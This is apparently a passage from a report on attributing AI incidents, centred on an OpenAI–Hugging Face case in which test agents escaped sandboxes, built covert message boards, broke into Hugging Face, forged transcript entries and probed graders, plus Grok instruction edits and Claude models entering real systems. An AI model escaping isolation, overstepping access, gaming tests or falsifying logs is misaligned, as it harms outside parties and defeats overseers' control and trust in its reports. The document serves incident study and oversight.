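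Technical standards may fill some of these gaps. Zhao and colleagues describe a draft from the Internet Engineering Task Force that would require systems that follow it to keep tamper-evident audit records. However, the draft creates no legal duty, and its minimum fields include the requested action but not details such as an email's recipient. If the retailer had recorded only that the agent edited some file at 02:20, and the agent edited files often, the chance of a coincidental entry might be 0.2 instead of 0.02, which would cut the likelihood ratio from 47.5 to 4.75.

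## Real investigations, 2025 to 2026

The retailer is invented, but since 2025 several real AI companies have had to explain publicly why one of their systems changed or did something nobody had approved. The best documented case is the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident of July 2026. Investigators at the two companies found unauthorised accounts, settings and intrusions, and had to work out what had caused them.

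### One attacker, two inquiries

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI tested the hacking skills of several models on a benchmark called ExploitGym. Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer, and OpenAI meant it to have no contact with the internet or the other agents. But the agents could install software from an internal service called Artifactory. They used it to exchange messages and reach the internet, and some of them then broke into Hugging Face, which runs a website where developers share AI models and datasets.

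No investigator knew all of this at the time. The table separates what people knew on each date from what they learned later, mostly from OpenAI's technical report of 26 August.

| Date in 2026 | Known at the time | Learned later |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission | Agents had been writing files to Artifactory since at least 20 April |
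| 27 June | A security alert led responders to an ExploitGym run | Agents had gained administrator access to Artifactory the day before |
| 5 July | After an outage late on 4 July, responders found an unauthorised account, plugins and configuration changes | Agents would set up a new message board within days of the repair |
| 16 July | Hugging Face reported an autonomous attacker but did not know which model it used | The attacker was a large group of OpenAI's test agents |
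| 19 July | A new alert at OpenAI also led to ExploitGym | Other ExploitGym agents had broken into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July |
| 20 July | The two companies found that their inquiries overlapped | About 700 agents had taken part in the attack |

On 27 June the responders had already linked the alert to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using Artifactory as a message board, but the on-call staff advised that nobody needed to stop the run. The evidence on 5 July was more serious, because the new account and plugins meant that someone or something had administrator access. Responders took the service offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials.

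According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders handling the July outage did not know about the message board or understand how much it mattered. Jackson and Ford (2026), in *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, count the May sighting among several chances OpenAI missed. The company had much of the evidence by early July, but it was spread among different people.

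Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes an intrusion by an autonomous agent system. The company reconstructed the intrusion from more than 17,000 recorded events, using an open-weight model for the analysis because the safety filters of commercial models had blocked requests that contained real attack data. It did not know which model the attacking system used, and suggested either a hosted model with its safeguards bypassed or an unrestricted open-weight one. Neither suggestion covered the actual source, a developer's own test that had gone wrong, so more analysis of the same events might have favoured one of the two without reaching the right answer.

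On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face about the intrusion, but only as a customer that wanted to know whether its own data was affected.

### How the two inquiries met

The alert on 19 July concerned activity inside OpenAI's own network that had not contributed to the Hugging Face intrusion. While investigating it, responders found Hugging Face credentials in a storage account at another company, which OpenAI calls Organization 1. The agents had used this account to hold data and tools. On 20 July, OpenAI told Hugging Face about the credentials so that it could replace them, and the two companies discovered three matches:

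- **Credentials.** Hugging Face had already replaced two of them while responding to its own intrusion.
- **A hostname.** The network name of OpenAI's Artifactory service appeared in Hugging Face's evidence.
- **A storage account.** So did the same account at Organization 1.

*Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reports that OpenAI realised what had happened when it learned that Hugging Face had already replaced the credentials. The match in credentials was not conclusive by itself, because the agents had found some Hugging Face credentials in public places, where another attacker could also have found them. OpenAI's report says only that the match made a shared incident possible.

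The storage account is weaker evidence than it seems, because an unrelated attacker who found it could have copied the credentials from it. The hostname is stronger evidence, because an outsider would have had little reason to route an attack through a service inside OpenAI's research network. The matches were also convincing because the two companies kept separate records, so an error in one company's logs could not have produced them.

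Even so, they showed only that the attack had passed through OpenAI's systems. An employee or an intruder in OpenAI's network could have left the same hostname. To attribute the attack to the models, investigators needed the transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning.

### Corrections to the public account

OpenAI (2026) announced on 21 July that its models had carried out the attack. That finding has held up, but several details changed. The statement mentioned a "pre-release model", and a week later the company said this was a research prototype it had never planned to release. Fortune (2026) reported on 29 July that Hugging Face had published a 23-page report, while OpenAI had added a short update and promised more.

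Hugging Face also made corrections. Its longer report covers about 17,600 attacker actions between 9 and 13 July, which the company recovered from the agent's logs on a code sandbox. According to Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, later edits changed the stated length of the attack. On 30 July the company also corrected its account to say that ExploitGym's maintainers had played no part, and that an unknown third party had set up an outside test system that the agents misused.

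The reported start date also changed. In Willison's timeline, which draws on a talk OpenAI gave in early August, an agent first discovered on 8 May that it could write files to Artifactory. The timeline includes the July outage but not the June alert. The technical report three weeks later added the alert and dated the first file to 20 April.

The agents' motive is still in dispute. OpenAI first said they wanted the test solutions, and its technical report still describes them as looking for solutions online. A separate review by METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, concluded that they mainly wanted to find out how the test was scored. Many already knew how to work out the required answer but believed that a grader would also check how they had obtained it, although OpenAI's version of the test had no such check.

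For the review, an AI classifier read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour. It tagged 97 as interested in the scoring and 89 as interested in solutions or other agents' runs. When limited to one main motive per agent, it chose the scoring for about 60% and solutions or other agents' runs for about 30%. The reviewers had no time to check these labels carefully and thought the two motives were often hard to separate.

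There is better evidence about why the agents started looking for shortcuts. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Of the tasks discussed on the message board, 93% were among those 198, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. This fits OpenAI's explanation that impossible tasks led its unusually persistent agents to look for ways around the test.

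### What the outside reviewers could reconstruct

Three researchers carried out the review, two from METR and one from Redwood. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits between 30 July and 16 August. At first they worked with about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. These turned out to cover only about 30% of the relevant activity. For the third visit, OpenAI searched for every ExploitGym agent that had interacted with the main message board, which brought the total to about 1,300 transcripts.

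With the larger set of records, the reviewers could follow how hundreds of agents had divided up the work, and they found false entries in the transcripts that an earlier search had missed. Records chosen for known signs of an attack tend to leave out evidence that investigators don't yet know to look for.

They counted roughly 1,200 agents that had sent over 70,000 messages and files. About 95% of the agents ran on the research prototype and 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also sells.

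#### Who wrote each message

It was hard to tell from Artifactory's records which agent had written a message. OpenAI had originally given many agents the same credentials, a common obstacle in such investigations. After the July repair, the agents found a way to post without logging in. They put made-up names on their messages, and some impersonated others, so on 13 July a group of agents began to use digital signatures. The reviewers found 19 agents with signing keys and about 430 digitally signed messages, less than 1% of the total.

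The reviewers therefore drew 100 messages at random and had an AI system search the transcripts for the action that produced each one. It found the exact action for 93. For six more it found only the likely agent, in some cases because the message came after the transcript ended, and it did not trace the remaining one.

From this they estimated that their transcripts included the agents behind well over 95% of the message board's activity, but only slightly more than 90% of the activity itself. The sample alone supports slightly weaker claims. At 95% confidence, tracing 99 of 100 messages to an agent means the true share could be as low as about 94.5%, and the share traceable to an exact action could be from 86% to 97%. A separate calculation supports their estimate, suggesting that sandbox resets had erased 3% to 4% of what these agents did after finding the board.

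#### When each action happened

The transcripts recorded roughly when an agent started and stopped, but not the time of each action. The reviewers looked for entries where an agent had seen the real time, for instance by asking its computer for the date, and estimated the times in between. If an agent saw 14:00 at entry 200 and 14:10 at entry 220, they would estimate 14:02:30 for entry 205.

To test the method, they hid known times and predicted them from the neighbouring ones. Across about 139,000 tests, the median error was 12 seconds and 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes, but the worst was about nine hours off. The test makes the method look better than it is, because known times tend to cluster, so most hidden ones had a close neighbour. OpenAI also supplied the true times of 20 actions, and the estimates for these were off by a few minutes at most. The estimates are accurate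 enough to follow the attack hour by hour, but they may not show which of two agents made a discovery first.

#### What was missing

Most of the transcripts were incomplete, either because a reset had erased some activity or because the record stopped early. The repair on 6 July had also cleared the first message board. The reviewers saw only one transcript from before that date and had to rely on OpenAI's assurance that no critical step was missing from the days in between.

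The second message board survived, but OpenAI copied it on 20 July, a day after agents had gained administrator access to the cluster that ran Artifactory. The reviewers had seen agents try and fail to delete messages. They thought it unlikely that any agent had succeeded, but could not rule it out. They also could not explain why many agents stopped at the same moment on 12 July, though they suspected that an outside process had ended the runs.

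### False entries and unreliable analysts

About 7% of the transcripts contained false entries made by agents. The false entries METR and Redwood found were small, obvious tests, but their search missed some known cases, so the true share is probably higher.

This finding is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's technical report, which says that none of the attempts OpenAI observed had affected the logs its graders and monitors use. Both could be true if those logs are separate from the transcripts the reviewers received. The reviewers had not seen OpenAI's report before it came out, and neither report establishes whether such a cleaner log exists. The answer matters a great deal for future investigations.

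Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long, too long for the reviewers to read themselves, so they had GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading, using about $400,000 worth of computing that OpenAI provided for free. The AI analysts produced well over a thousand pages and made serious mistakes. One left a large amount of data out of a chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two datasets. They also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about. For example, one summary did not make clear that an agent had acted maliciously and deceptively when it submitted harmful code with an innocent description.

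GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models that took part in the attack. The reviewers did not catch it lying, but they were not confident they would have noticed. A model from another company would have avoided this conflict of interest, though not the ordinary errors. For key findings, it would help to have people check a random sample of the original passages, including some that the AI analysts had judged unimportant.

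The terms of the review also limited it. OpenAI set the period to examine, which left out the later attacks on its own network, and it could remove any non-public information from the published text. METR acknowledges that its wish not to discourage companies from inviting reviewers in future affected some of its judgement calls, but it stands by its conclusions. The reviewers also could not run the research prototype, which OpenAI had sensibly locked away after the incident, so they could not replay the agents' decisions with one detail changed.

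### Changes to Grok's instructions

In February 2025, users of Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, found a line in its instructions telling it to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, one of xAI's founders, said that an employee had added the line without approval and that the company had removed it. Users could check the wording because Grok had shown it to them, but only xAI could check who had written it.

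In May 2025, Grok began to bring up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated posts on X. xAI said the next day that someone had made an unauthorised change to the bot's instructions at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May. The change directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic and had bypassed the company's normal review.

The precise time suggests that xAI had a record of the edit, but it published neither the record nor a name. It promised to stop employees from changing the instructions without review, which implies that an employee was responsible. The public replies prove that Grok's behaviour changed, but they don't show whether an employee acted alone, an outsider used a stolen password or a manager approved the change. Outsiders had to trust xAI's account because it held the evidence, as they had to trust Anthropic's account of its infrastructure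 bugs that year.

A third episode, in July, looked similar from outside but had a different explanation. After Grok posted antisemitic messages, xAI blamed a software update that had mistakenly restored outdated instructions for 16 hours. The company said it had experimented with the instructions to find the lines responsible. Such tests can show which words caused the behaviour, but not how those words got into the live system.

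xAI began publishing Grok's instructions after the May incident, so anyone can now compare one version with the next. A published file still doesn't prove that the live service uses the same text. Hardware attestation that covered the instructions could provide better evidence, if outsiders were able to check it.

### Claude models in outside systems

Between 30 July and 9 September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models had entered real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had given the models internet access. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository.

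Anthropic had the records of the tests, so establishing which model had acted was easier than establishing why it had done so. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company judged the behaviour misaligned because the models had pursued their tasks recklessly and discounted evidence that the systems were real. It found no attempt at concealment in these four cases.

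Anthropic's first explanation was that Claude had believed the targets were simulated. The edited replays described earlier weakened that explanation, and the assessment replaced it. Anthropic could run these replays because it still had the recorded situations and a working copy of the model, whereas the reviewers of the OpenAI incident had only the records.

The configuration error let Claude reach real systems, but Claude itself carried on after seeing signs that they were real. Correcting the network settings would prevent the same accident without changing how the model responds to such signs.

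An organisation whose systems Claude entered could check its own logs for the intrusion. An outsider could check the finding about recklessness only with the full transcripts and the ability to run the same model on them.

### Which evidence was decisive

| Case | Decisive evidence | Lost or unavailable | What outsiders could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | Matches between two companies' records, followed by the agents' transcripts | The first message board, parts of most transcripts, and access to the main model | Hugging Face could check the attack on its systems, and three reviewers could check most of the agents' activity |
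| Grok, February and May 2025 | The visible instruction in February, and xAI's internal findings in May | Any public record of who made the edits | The wording in February and the strange replies in May, but not who was responsible |
| Claude in outside systems | Test records and edited replays | A reliable account from the model of why it acted | Affected organisations could check for intrusions, but not Anthropic's finding about the model |

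The Grok incidents concerned instructions and the Claude incidents concerned actions, so none of these cases shows how to attribute a covert change to a model's weights.

Training did change the weights of OpenAI's research prototype, but not covertly. The company reviewed its training records and found that attempts to probe forbidden parts of the system became more common during one training run, and that training sometimes rewarded them. In rare cases, agents also learned during training to communicate through improvised channels, and training reinforced this. OpenAI thinks this habit probably made the idea of using Artifactory as a message board more obvious to the agents during the tests. A comparison of the weights before and after training would probably show the results of ordinary training.

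In each case, investigators also had something visible to start from, such as an outage, a strange reply or an entry in another company's logs. A backdoor in the weights might have no visible effect until its trigger appeared months later. By then, the operator could easily have deleted the records of who had written to the weights file.
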